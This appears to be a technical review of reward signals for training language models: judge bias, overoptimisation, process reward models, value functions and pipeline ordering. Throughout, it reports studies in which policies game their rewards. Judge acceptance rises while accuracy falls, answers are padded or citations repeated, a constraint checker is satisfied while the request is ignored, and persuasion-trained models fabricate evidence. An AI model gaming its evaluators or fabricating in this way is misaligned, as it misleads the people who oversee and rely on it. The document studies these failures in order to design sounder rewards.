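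Bias in a judge's scores does more harm in training than noise. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Noise tends to average out because it favours different answers on different occasions, while bias consistently favours the same kind of answer. Reinforcement learning can withstand a lot of noise. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) corrupted the answer keys for some of their training problems. Llama on mathematics and Qwen on graph problems did worse on tests once half the keys were wrong, and Qwen models with more relevant pretraining were less affected.

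Human judges have biases too. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) cites experiments in which both people and reward models preferred convincingly written answers to correct ones, and others in which RLHF taught models to mislead human evaluators. Replacing an AI judge with people would therefore change the biases without removing them.

### When the score rises and quality does not

Gao and colleagues measured what happens as a policy trains against an imperfect reward model. Their large reward model labelled 100,000 comparisons, smaller reward models learned from them, and policies trained against the smaller ones. The policy's score from the large model rose at first and then fell, while its score from the small model kept rising. This is overoptimisation. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true gain followed

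gain = d (α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. Differentiating shows that the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance. In terms of KL divergence, a policy that goes 7.4 times as far as the best stopping point has lost everything it gained. DPO doesn't avoid the problem by dropping the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to DPO and similar methods.

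The failure is easy to see in mathematics, because researchers can check the judge's scores against a hidden answer key. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models on school arithmetic, with rewards from judges that never saw the right answer. The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter policy before and after 150 training steps.

| Source of the reward | Accuracy (%) | Answers the judge accepts (%) |
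|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61 → 43 | 78 → 99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61 → 44 | 65 → 93 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61 → 59 | 69 → 90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61 → 61 | 66 → 78 |
| Answer key | 61 → 65 | – |

Better judges limited the damage, but none produced a clear improvement. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted one answer in which every step was sound except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. A smaller, 0.5-billion-parameter policy gained little even from the answer key, so the judges alone can't explain its failure to improve. However, training with one judge reduced its accuracy from 33% to 2%, while that judge accepted every answer.

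Zhou found the same pattern when Qwen3-4B judged its own answers and trained on them with DPO. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. Accuracy was low because the answer format left little room for reasoning. When the model could reason at length, it was right 84% of the time, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only about 9 points. Self-judging is thus most dangerous on problems the model usually gets wrong, where extra supervision would be most useful.

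A model can raise its score more easily by changing an answer's length or tone than by improving its substance. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a reward for lawyerly style lowered accuracy on yes-or-no legal questions from 50% to 7%. Answers grew until they hit the length limit, often before the model had stated its verdict. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a reward based on the proportion of citations that were genuine. The model learned to repeat genuine citations, which lowered the share of invented ones. Citations per answer rose from 3.2 to 12.5, but the legal work improved little.

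Correcting for length doesn't always stop answers from growing. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), an experiment on moral arguments, a penalty cancelled the judge's preference for longer answers. Answers still grew, partly because the judge rewarded assertive phrases, which tended to appear in longer answers. The model became more decisive without showing better judgement. Rewarding persuasion itself is worse. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), models that played prosecutors and were rewarded for changing a juror's mind fabricated more evidence as training went on.

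Rubrics can fail because of the judge or because of the list of criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and examined the criteria it newly credited at each checkpoint. In medicine, the share of these that three stronger models all rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. About a third of the false credits were for answers that met only some parts of a multi-part criterion, like the lenient judge's error in the bicarbonate example.

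A stronger judge can't make up for an incomplete rubric. After Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy in medicine with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the three stronger models preferred its answers to the original model's on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and far less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. This imbalance probably caused the drop in quality, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether changing it would help.

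### Remedies and their evidence

The best-supported remedy is to use a verifiable check wherever one exists. When Zhou replaced the model's own verdicts with exact matching against the answer key and kept everything else the same, acceptance stopped diverging from accuracy, and accuracy rose by about three points.

When there is no answer key, the judge can produce its own answer before considering the policy's. This lowered the share of wrong answers that Zhou's judge accepted from 72% to 1%, and when the method supplied the reward, false acceptances stayed at zero throughout training. Merely telling the judge to recompute the answer had not helped. The method requires a judge that can solve the problem and a problem with a single right answer, so it doesn't extend to essays or medical advice.

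Combining judges helps less than expected because they tend to miss the same errors. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models that had to be unanimous still accepted 55% of the wrong answers from Zhou's trained policy, and training against such a panel didn't solve the problem.

Rewriting a judge's instructions has a poor record. Liu and colleagues added rules for detecting the fake refusals, but gpt-oss-120b still missed them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimiser raised a judge's score from 23% to 80% by copying wording that the judge favoured. After six rounds of refining its instructions, a code judge was still unreliable when measured against expert labels. There is less evidence for a more thorough approach, which is to collect new judgements on the current policy's answers and retrain the judge as the policy changes. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest updating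 rubrics during training but did not test this. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubrics before training starts, and describes another method that drops some criteria at random at each step so that the rubric varies between steps.

A KL limit stops the policy from moving far enough to exploit the reward model fully. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping early, and Liu and colleagues found that it did not prevent the exploitation of judges without reasoning. Aouad and colleagues' formula implies that the limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

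The training reward usually keeps rising, so it can't show when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those answers are when the rubric is removed. As the policy learns the rubric's criteria, this difference shrinks. In all four of their main training runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the three stronger models rated the policy highest. With the weak judge, those ratings peaked midway through training, while the judge's own scores kept rising to the end.

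## Scoring individual reasoning steps

A process reward model scores each step of an answer, while a judge scores the answer as a whole. Early experiments with process reward models were encouraging, but DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had abandoned them, partly because policies learn to exploit them. Some of the newest work takes step scores from value functions, and the benefit depends heavily on the number of attempts per update.

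### Three meanings of a step score

A step score can mean that the step is correct, that the policy is likely to succeed from that point, or that the step raised the policy's chance of success. In the attempt below to solve 5(x − 3) = 2x + 6, the policy makes a mistake and then corrects it. The success rates are illustrative.

| Line | Correct? | Success rate before | Success rate after | Change |
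|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 5x − 15 = 2x + 6 | Yes | 0.25 | 0.40 | +0.15 |
| 2. 2x + 6 = 5x − 15 | Yes | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 3. 6 = 3x − 15 | Yes | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| 4. 3x = −9, so x = −3 | No | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.50 |
| 5. Check: −3 gives −30 on the left and 0 on the right. So 3x = 21 and x = 7 | Yes | 0.10 | 1.00 | +0.90 |

Line 2 only swaps the two sides, so it gets full marks for correctness but none for progress. Line 4 is wrong, but the success rate after it is above zero because the policy sometimes checks its answer.

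Papers also define correctness differently. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) labels every step after the first major mistake as incorrect, so line 5 would count as incorrect even though it repairs the error. The rubric in *VersaPRM* (2025) rates a correct but redundant step "OK" and reserves "GOOD" for steps that also show a sensible direction. *LeanPRM* (2026) marks the first unjustified step as the error, even if it is true, while the benchmark ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution.

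Success rates depend on which model continues the solution. A very strong model might reach x = 7 from any of these lines, even the wrong one, and then every line would have a success rate near 1 and a change near 0.

### Right answers with faulty working

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among solutions with the right answer, how often human raters found a mistake in the working. They also trained two reward models. After each step, the outcome reward model predicted whether the final answer would be right, and the process reward model predicted whether the steps so far were correct. The process reward model learned from 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake.

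At test time, the policy made 96 attempts at each problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. Reinforcement learning consisted of selecting good attempts, or good individual steps, and running supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on them.

| Training | Choice among attempts | Wrong final answers (%) | Faulty working (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
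| SFT on human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| SFT on human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| SFT on human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning on outcome scores | Outcome reward model | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning on step scores | Process reward model | 12.9 | 3.8 |

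Training with final-answer rewards produced nearly as many right answers as imitating human solutions, but much more faulty reasoning. Using human step labels brought little improvement over the outcome reward model, and the differences among the last four rows of the table are smaller than the disagreement between raters. The outcome reward model's predictions agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on, though Uesato and colleagues caution that this result may be specific to GSM8K.

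*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer advantage for step labels, using a stronger model, harder problems and far more data. OpenAI's labellers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to problems from the MATH data set. They stopped at the first mistake, so labelling a wrong solution took about as much work as finding that mistake. The researchers mostly showed them solutions that reached a wrong answer but scored highly with the current process reward model. In smaller simulated experiments, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

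The resulting model, based on GPT-4, scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. When it chose among many attempts at a problem, it picked a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting. The process and outcome reward models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical data, using the large process reward model as the labeller. Training on step labels gave better results at every data size.

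However, they used the scores only to choose among finished solutions, not to train a policy. Selection tests a scorer much less severely than reinforcement learning does, because the policy that writes the solutions never adapts to the scores.

### Labels from repeated completions

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human labellers with a second model that completes each partial solution several times. A checker grades the final answers, and a step counts as good if at least one completion reaches the correct answer. The training set had about 440,000 solutions, with eight completions per step. If the average solution had six steps, labelling them would take about 21 million completions.

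The rule tends to label wrong steps as good. Each completion from the wrong fourth line above succeeds with probability 0.10, so the chance that at least one of eight succeeds and earns the line a good label is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. With four completions, it is 34%. On 160 steps that Wang, Li and colleagues labelled by hand, the automatic labels were 86% accurate with four completions and less accurate with more. Using the share of successful completions as the label avoids this problem, but it made no clear difference to the resulting scorer.

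They then trained policies with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the standard reinforcement learning method before GRPO, and gave the reward either once per attempt or after each step. These are the results for Mistral-7B.

| Training | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 77.9 | 28.6 |
| SFT on its own correct attempts | 79.0 | 29.9 |
| PPO, outcome reward model | 81.8 | 31.3 |
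| PPO, process reward model | 84.1 | 33.0 |

Step scores added about two points, but the outcome rewards came from a learned model, even though a program could have checked these problems' known answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show that step scores improve on a verifiable reward.

The scorer also lost its usefulness as the policy improved. Before reinforcement learning, using it to choose among 256 attempts per problem gave 37.3% accuracy on 500 MATH problems, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. After reinforcement learning, the scorer reached 41.1% and the majority vote 42.3%.

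### Progress, step pairs and implicit rewards

*Rewarding Progress* (2024) argues that a step's reward should be the change it makes in the success rate. Line 2 would then receive no reward, and line 4 would receive a penalty. The paper measures this change with a separate "prover" model, so the score reflects whether a step helps a solver other than the current policy. In a toy task with exact success rates, a policy trained this way reached 100% accuracy in 350 iterations.

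Estimated changes are much noisier. With eight completions before line 1 and eight after it, the estimated change is typically off by 0.23, which is more than the true change of 0.15.

Another option is to apply a preference loss such as DPO to two possible next steps from the same partial solution. The shared opening cancels out, so the update depends only on the steps that differ. *PRO-Step* (2026) built 15,877 such pairs for a model that searches documents before answering, using another model as the labeller. Its audit compared the labeller with stronger models using kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for final answers and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the labeller had to make a subjective judgement about whether a passage of thinking added useful new information.

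Implicit process rewards need no step labels at all. They use the formula behind DPO to turn the probabilities of a language model into a score for each token:

score of token t = β log (π_score(yₜ) / π_ref(yₜ))

Here π_score is a model trained so that the sum of these scores predicts whether the whole attempt is right, and π_ref is a reference model. If β is 0.05 and π_score gives "−9" a probability of 0.1 while π_ref gives it 0.5, the token's score is −0.08. Training targets only the total, so the model can divide it among tokens in whatever way helps predict outcomes.

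*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trained such scorers on eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems and used them to choose among finished attempts. Adding real step labels brought no further improvement. PRIME (Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards), a 2025 method, uses this kind of scorer during reinforcement learning. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* explains, PRIME keeps updating the scorer with the checker's verdicts on the policy's fresh attempts, then adds the token scores to the final-answer reward. The updates address the staleness seen in Math-Shepherd. According to *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025), PRIME works only where the outcome is simply right or wrong. That paper's own variant learns from pairs of attempts instead.

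### How summed scores reward padding

Reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards in an attempt. If every acceptable step earns a positive score, the policy can raise its total by writing more steps. Suppose a process reward model gives 0.9 to sound or harmless steps and 0.1 to wrong ones, and the policy's initial success rate is 0.25.

| Attempt | Sum of scores | Lowest score | Total change in success rate |
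|---|---|---|---|
| Four sound steps, right answer | 3.6 | 0.9 | +0.75 |
| The same with six filler steps | 9.0 | 0.9 | +0.75 |
| Three sound steps, one wrong, six filler, wrong answer | 8.2 | 0.1 | −0.25 |
| Ten filler steps, no answer | 9.0 | 0.9 | −0.25 |

When step scores are summed, a padded wrong answer can earn more than twice the reward of a concise right one. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports this failure in a training run. Steps that consisted of thinking aloud scored highly, so the policy learned to write only those steps, without solving the problem.

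Its remedy, PURE, scores an attempt by its lowest-scoring step, so extra steps can't raise the total. An attempt with no errors and no final answer still gets 0.9, as the last row shows, so PURE combines the step scores with the checker's reward. PURE also penalizes the steps before the worst one, because they all receive the worst step's score. In the paper's example, all the steps became less likely, and the first wrong step's probability fell most.

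When each step is scored by the change in success rate, padding a solution with extra steps doesn't raise the total, because the intermediate values cancel and leave only the final result minus the starting rate. This works only if the developer counts losses as well as gains. In the five-line attempt above, the gains alone add up to 1.25, while a direct solution earns 0.75. A policy rewarded only for gains could therefore increase its reward by making mistakes and then fixing them.

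### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on DeepSeek-R1 lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, intermediate steps are hard to check for correctness, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, a learned scorer leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra computation and complicates the whole process. DeepSeek still considered such models good at ranking finished answers. The paper gives no measurements for these claims, but other evidence supports each of the three reasons.

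Lightman and colleagues got clear step boundaries by first training their model to put each step on its own line. A long chain of reasoning in which the model tries an idea, drops it and returns to it later has no natural step boundaries. A labeller who marks everything after the first mistake as wrong would also penalise most of the useful exploration.

Formal checking doesn't remove the labelling problem either. *LeanPRM* translates each step into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. In one of its examples, the mathematics was sound, but the translation named a library theorem in a form that Lean didn't accept, so the step got the label "theorem misapplication".

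*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that, in general, a learned step scorer brings back the vulnerability to reward hacking that verifiable rewards had removed. It proposes checking steps with a program instead, which requires tasks whose steps are formally specified. A more cautious use of step scores is to select training data. Yu and colleagues describe PROF, which keeps only the attempts whose step scores agree with the final result.

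### Value functions as step scores

A value function predicts the policy's chance of success from the text so far. It learns from the policy's own attempts, with each attempt's final reward as the target at every token, so it needs no step labels or step boundaries. PPO converts its predictions into advantages:

advantage at step t = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

Each δ is the change in predicted success over one step, and λ is a number from 0 to 1. After the last step, the actual reward takes the place of the prediction. The table below shows the advantages for the five-line attempt when the predictions are accurate. The group-average column shows GRPO's advantage without dividing by the standard deviation.

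| Line | Group average | Value function, λ = 1 | Value function, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.75 | +0.75 | +0.15 |
| 2 | +0.75 | +0.60 | 0 |
| 3 | +0.75 | +0.60 | +0.20 |
| 4 (wrong) | +0.75 | +0.40 | −0.50 |
| 5 | +0.75 | +0.90 | +0.90 |

With λ = 1, the wrong line still gains probability here because this attempt happened to recover. Of ten attempts with the same mistake, one would recover and score +0.40 and nine would fail and score −0.60, an average of −0.50. So λ = 1 is right on average but very noisy. Setting λ to 0 removes that noise but makes the update depend entirely on the predictions. With an intermediate value such as 0.99, a reward that arrives 1,000 tokens later keeps only 0.004% of its weight, so recent methods bring λ closer to 1 as attempts get longer.

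Value functions fell out of favour partly because training with them was unstable. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, looked for the causes by training a small model on 1,460 problems it could already solve, where a sound method should approach a perfect score. They found that the value function often predicted success rates below 0 or above 1. It also learned from targets that contained its own earlier predictions, so it seemed almost perfectly accurate while training was failing. Finally, dividing advantages by their spread across the batch kept updates large when the policy had little left to learn.

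With these faults corrected and a different clipping rule, training with one attempt per problem matched or beat Dr. GRPO with sixteen, at the same total number of attempts. This held for mixture-of-experts models of 30 billion parameters. The comparison doesn't include the value function's computation.

### Showing the value function the answer

Developers discard the value function after training, so its input can include material that the policy never receives. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, show that with λ = 1, adding such material leaves the policy's average update unchanged and can make updates less noisy. The material must not depend on the token being scored, so it can include a reference answer or other attempts at the same problem, but not feedback on the finished attempt. Self-distillation can use such feedback, but it also changes the training objective.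 *Privy to the Foil* (2026) gives its value function extra information for the same reason.

In four experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model, Venkatraman and colleagues got higher rewards with an informed value function than with an ordinary one or a group average. The gain was largest on Sudoku, where judging a half-filled grid without the solution means solving much of the puzzle. When the task was to predict what programs do, the value function was given only the other three attempts and their rewards, and it still helped. All these scores are training rewards from two or three runs each, so they don't measure how well the policies would do on new problems.

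Qi and colleagues found that giving the value function the answer improved held-out accuracy on AIME 2025 when they trained on about 40,000 problems. When they trained on only 1,460, test accuracy rose faster with the answer than without it, but also peaked and fell earlier. Giving the value function the answer made no difference when the reward came from a rubric.

In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared an informed value function with an uninformed one. By the last token of a mathematics solution, the informed one explained 97% of the variation in rewards and the uninformed one explained 53%. Yet the accuracy of the resulting policies never differed by more than 0.9 points on validation problems. Much of the improvement in prediction came near the end of the solution, when there were few choices left to influence.

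### When a value function beats GRPO

Wei and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons of PPO and GRPO typically used a single batch size, which is the number of attempts per update. They varied the batch size across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. The mathematics runs used Qwen2.5-3B, and the terminal runs used Qwen3.5-4B, which carried out long tasks by typing commands into a computer. The table gives average test scores, and all the PPO scores use the same λ setting.

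| Attempts per update | Mathematics, GRPO | Mathematics, PPO | Terminal, GRPO | Terminal, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3 | 43.0 | – | – |
| 16 | 43.3 | 45.2 | – | – |
| 128 | – | – | 29.1 | 33.8 |
| 256 | 46.5 | 47.3 | – | – |
| 512 | – | – | 32.9 | 37.5 |
| 1,024 | 48.3 | 48.1 | – | – |
| 2,048 | – | – | 38.9 | 39.1 |
| 4,096 | 48.1 | 48.2 | – | – |

PPO leads when attempts are scarce, and the lead disappears as batches grow. Wei and colleagues explain this with a formula for how closely an update agrees with the ideal direction, where 1 is perfect agreement:

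agreement ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

B is the batch size, ν measures the noise, and c is the agreement that remains when the noise has averaged out. A value function lowers ν, but its errors also lower c when λ is below 1. If GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 4,000, and PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 1,000, then PPO has higher agreement with a batch of 128 attempts (0.27 versus 0.18), but GRPO has higher agreement with 65,536 (0.97 versus 0.79).

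Tests on simulated robots, where the ideal direction could be measured closely, confirmed the formula. For a running robot, GRPO's noise rose from 144 to 4,032 as episodes grew from 5 to 200 actions. This suggests that step-level credit matters more on longer tasks. Consistent with this, GRPO needed larger batches to catch up in the terminal runs than in mathematics. But those two settings differ in many other ways, and each terminal result comes from a single training run.

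The value function saved computation only when each update used few attempts. In the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 attempts per update took about 91 processor-hours and scored about as well as GRPO with 512, which took 342. The 91 hours exclude roughly 50 spent training the value function beforehand, but even with those included, PPO would use less than half as much computation as GRPO. At 2,048 attempts, GRPO reached the same score as PPO with 18% to 29% less computation.

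These crossover points may depend on the training setup. Wei and colleagues' PPO rescales advantages across each batch, which Qi and colleagues advise against. Without it, a better value function might keep its lead at larger batches. The effect could be small, since dropping the rescaling gave Qi and colleagues only a modest gain on their larger problem set.

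## Choosing the signals and ordering the stages

Few projects need every kind of supervision, and some kinds do harm when used at the wrong stage. Five questions narrow the choice. Their order matters because each answer limits the options for the next.

| Question | Answer | What to use | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a program check the answers? | Yes | Final-answer rewards, with the same program filtering demonstrations and revisions | Strong |
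| | No | Go to the last question | |
| How often does the model succeed now? | Sometimes | GRPO | Strong |
| | Never | Worked solutions, critiques or partial solutions | Strong for SFT, moderate for the others |
| | Always | No more training on those problems | Strong |
| Is a stronger teacher available? | Yes, for solutions only | SFT, then GRPO | Strong for mathematics, in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters |
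| | Yes, with token probabilities | SFT, then on-policy distillation | Strong, but only for suitable teachers |
| | No | Specialists trained from the model itself | Moderate |
| Does the environment explain failures? | Yes | Critiques and revisions, or short hints at single faulty turns | Moderate; the largest gains are on puzzles |
| Who can judge what no program can? | People, or a model that agrees with them | Rubrics or comparisons, after the checkable stages | Moderate; scores can drift away from quality |

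The checker comes first because substitutes for it have proved unreliable. Rahman and colleagues tried two. The first rewarded attempts that agreed with the majority of the policy's attempts, and it helped only models with extra pretraining on mathematics. With this reward, Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions for a while but collapsed after 500 steps, because a policy can always earn the reward by writing the same thing every time. The second rewarded confidence, and performance collapsed in every setting.

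A checker can also be too narrow. The AI company Reflection trained its open model Beam on requests with constraints such as a length limit. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), when only a program checked the constraint, the model learned to satisfy the program without addressing the request. Reflection therefore required each answer to pass both the program and a judge that assessed whether it addressed the request.

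For a model that rarely succeeds, the SFT stage can determine whether reinforcement learning works at all. Rahman and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 mathematics problems, then applied reinforcement learning under three poor conditions: only eight training problems, an answer key that was 70% wrong, or majority votes as rewards. Reinforcement learning brought no gain after SFT on final solutions alone, and modest gains in two of the three conditions after SFT on long reasoning. It brought larger gains in all three when the model was pretrained on another 52 billion tokens of mathematics before the long-reasoning SFT.

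A developer with a stronger teacher model should test it before a long training run. *Verify Before You Distill* (2026) tests the teacher with the same checker as the student. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) compares the two models' most probable next tokens along the student's text, and finds that the teacher's supervision is harder to use when few of those tokens overlap. If the teacher supplies only solutions, the best-supported choice is SFT followed by GRPO. Limozin and colleagues found that faulty baselines had made this sequence look worse than it is.

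### A hypothetical project with 10,000 problems

Suppose a developer has 10,000 mathematics problems with known answers and written solutions. The policy has already been through SFT on long reasoning. A critic about the same size as the policy has access to the answer key. An attempt averages 4,000 tokens and a critique averages 500.

The policy tries every problem eight times. It solves 2,000 problems every time, 5,000 only some of the time, and 3,000 never. All the numbers in this project are invented, but sorting problems by how often a model solves them is common. Rahman and colleagues, for example, kept only problems that a model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts.

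| Problems | Signal | Attempts | Tokens the policy writes | Critic calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | Trial only | 80,000 | 320 million | 0 |
| 5,000 sometimes solved | GRPO, eight attempts per problem, four passes | 160,000 | 640 million | 0 |
| 3,000 never solved | Critiques and revisions of four failed attempts per problem | 12,000 | 48 million | 12,000 |
| 2,000 still unsolved | Part of the written solution, three groups of eight attempts per problem | 48,000 | 96 million | 0 |
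| 2,000 always solved | None, but retest 200 for forgetting | 1,600 | 6 million | 0 |

The policy generates about 1.1 billion tokens in total, and the critic generates 6 million and processes at least 48 million as input. These figures leave out the computation for the updates. The fourth row assumes that critiques make a third of the 3,000 problems solvable, and that each hinted attempt needs only 2,000 new tokens because the prompt supplies the rest. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the share of problems that critiques made solvable was 55% for a weak model and a fifth for a stronger one.

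Critiques don't require an especially large number of tokens at these rates. The policy and critic together write about 54,000 tokens for each problem that becomes solvable, compared with 32,000 for each problem in one pass of GRPO. The developer should read a sample of the 3,000 problems before generating any critiques. Reflection found many tasks that seemed hard only because of missing context, formatting errors, overly strict memory limits or websites that the model couldn't reach. Impossible tasks can encourage a model to cheat.

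Starting with the 5,000 may also help the policy solve some of the 3,000. It could already solve many of those occasionally, since a policy that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 66% chance of failing all eight trial attempts.

The sorting goes out of date as the policy learns. Repeating all of it would use another 320 million tokens, as much as two passes of GRPO. But GRPO's attempts already show how the 5,000 problems are changing, so only the 3,000 need a new trial, which uses 96 million tokens. The developer should re-sort after any stage that changes the policy sharply, such as another round of SFT, and whenever fewer than about half the GRPO groups are mixed.

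A problem shouldn't be moved after a single unanimous group. A policy that solves a problem 90% of the time has a 43% chance of getting eight out of eight but only a 19% chance of getting sixteen out of sixteen, so waiting for two unanimous groups of eight in a row avoids many premature moves. If the training reward has stopped rising and test scores are flat, re-sorting the problems may not be enough. Rahman and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that more reinforcement learning is unlikely to help, and recommend using the compute for better pretraining or SFT instead.

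### How documented pipelines order the stages

Zhao and colleagues explain the usual order of the stages by what each one does. Training on text the model didn't write can let it produce new behaviour, training on its own attempts improves behaviour it can already produce, and distillation preserves the result or transfers it to another model.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) set the pattern that many later developers adapted. An earlier version, R1-Zero, had skipped SFT and learned to reason well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek-R1 therefore went through four stages:

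1. SFT on thousands of long solutions in a readable, conversational style.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with rewards from fixed rules and an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. SFT on about 600,000 correct reasoning samples from the resulting model and 200,000 samples of other kinds, the figures that *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) gives.
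4. Reinforcement learning on all kinds of task, now with preference rewards as well.

Learned preference rewards came last because a policy can exploit them. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* argues that they were workable only after the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid.

Alibaba used a shorter process to train its smaller Qwen3 models. These models learned first from a larger model's solutions, then from the larger model's token probabilities on their own attempts. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares this distillation with reinforcement learning for the 8-billion-parameter model, measuring the share of AIME 2024 problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning left that share at 90.0%, while distillation raised it to 93.3%. The gain is one problem on a 30-problem test, so it is only weak evidence that distillation widened the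 range of problems the model could solve.

DeepSeek (2026) released DeepSeek-V4 on 24 April. Its pipeline trains a separate specialist for each field, such as mathematics, programming, agent tasks and instruction-following. Each specialist goes through SFT and then GRPO with rewards suited to its field. As *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains, on-policy distillation then replaces the mixed reinforcement learning stage of the previous model, and merges more than ten specialists into one student. The loss is

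loss = Σ wᵢ KL(π_student ‖ π_specialist i)

where wᵢ is the weight of specialist i. The student writes the attempts and learns from the specialist in the relevant field.

DeepSeek computes this reverse KL over the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, because estimates from sampled tokens varied widely and often made training unstable. Storing every probability would take too much memory, so the system stores only the specialist's last internal vector at each position and rebuilds the probabilities from it during the update. Estimates from sampled tokens need less memory and can also work, since *Motif 3* (2026) describes merging seven specialists using only the probability of each sampled token.

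For tasks that no program can check, DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model. Instead, the policy judges attempts against rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it both to write and to judge. DeepSeek says this gives robust scores with few human labels, but gives no measurements with the claim. Measurements would be useful because, in Zhou's experiment, a model that judged its own answers accepted more and more of them without becoming more accurate.

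DeepSeek also says that distillation avoids the losses that usually come with averaging models' weights or with mixed reinforcement learning. It doesn't compare the methods directly in its description of the change, but Reflection published Beam's scores beside those of its teachers. Beam merges two expert teachers, one in reasoning and agent tasks and the other in conversation, safety and instruction-following. A dash means the expert did not teach that kind of task.

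| Test | Agentic expert | Alignment expert | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 43.4 | – | 40.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 62.2 | – | 67.1 |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 97.3 | – | 96.9 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 66.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| IFBench (instruction-following) | – | 77.3 | 79.3 |

The merged model beat the better expert on 11 of the 15 tests, and its largest loss was 3.2 points, on DeepSWE. But on tasks that combined the two experts' styles, merged models sometimes ignored small changes to the prompt, such as a request for a different output format.

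Developers disagree about how to prepare the student for merging. Reflection first ran SFT on the experts' training data and on text the experts had written. The student did not match the experts after SFT alone, but distillation worked better when SFT came first. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a merge of twelve specialists, argues that SFT on teachers' text does not help the student with its own mistakes. This objection applies more to stopping at SFT than to starting with it. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) averages the specialists' weights to make the student, then uses the same specialists as its teachers.

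Reflection also rewrote the reasoning in its SFT chat data to be shorter and less formulaic. This didn't change the starting score, but scores rose much faster under the same reinforcement learning recipe.

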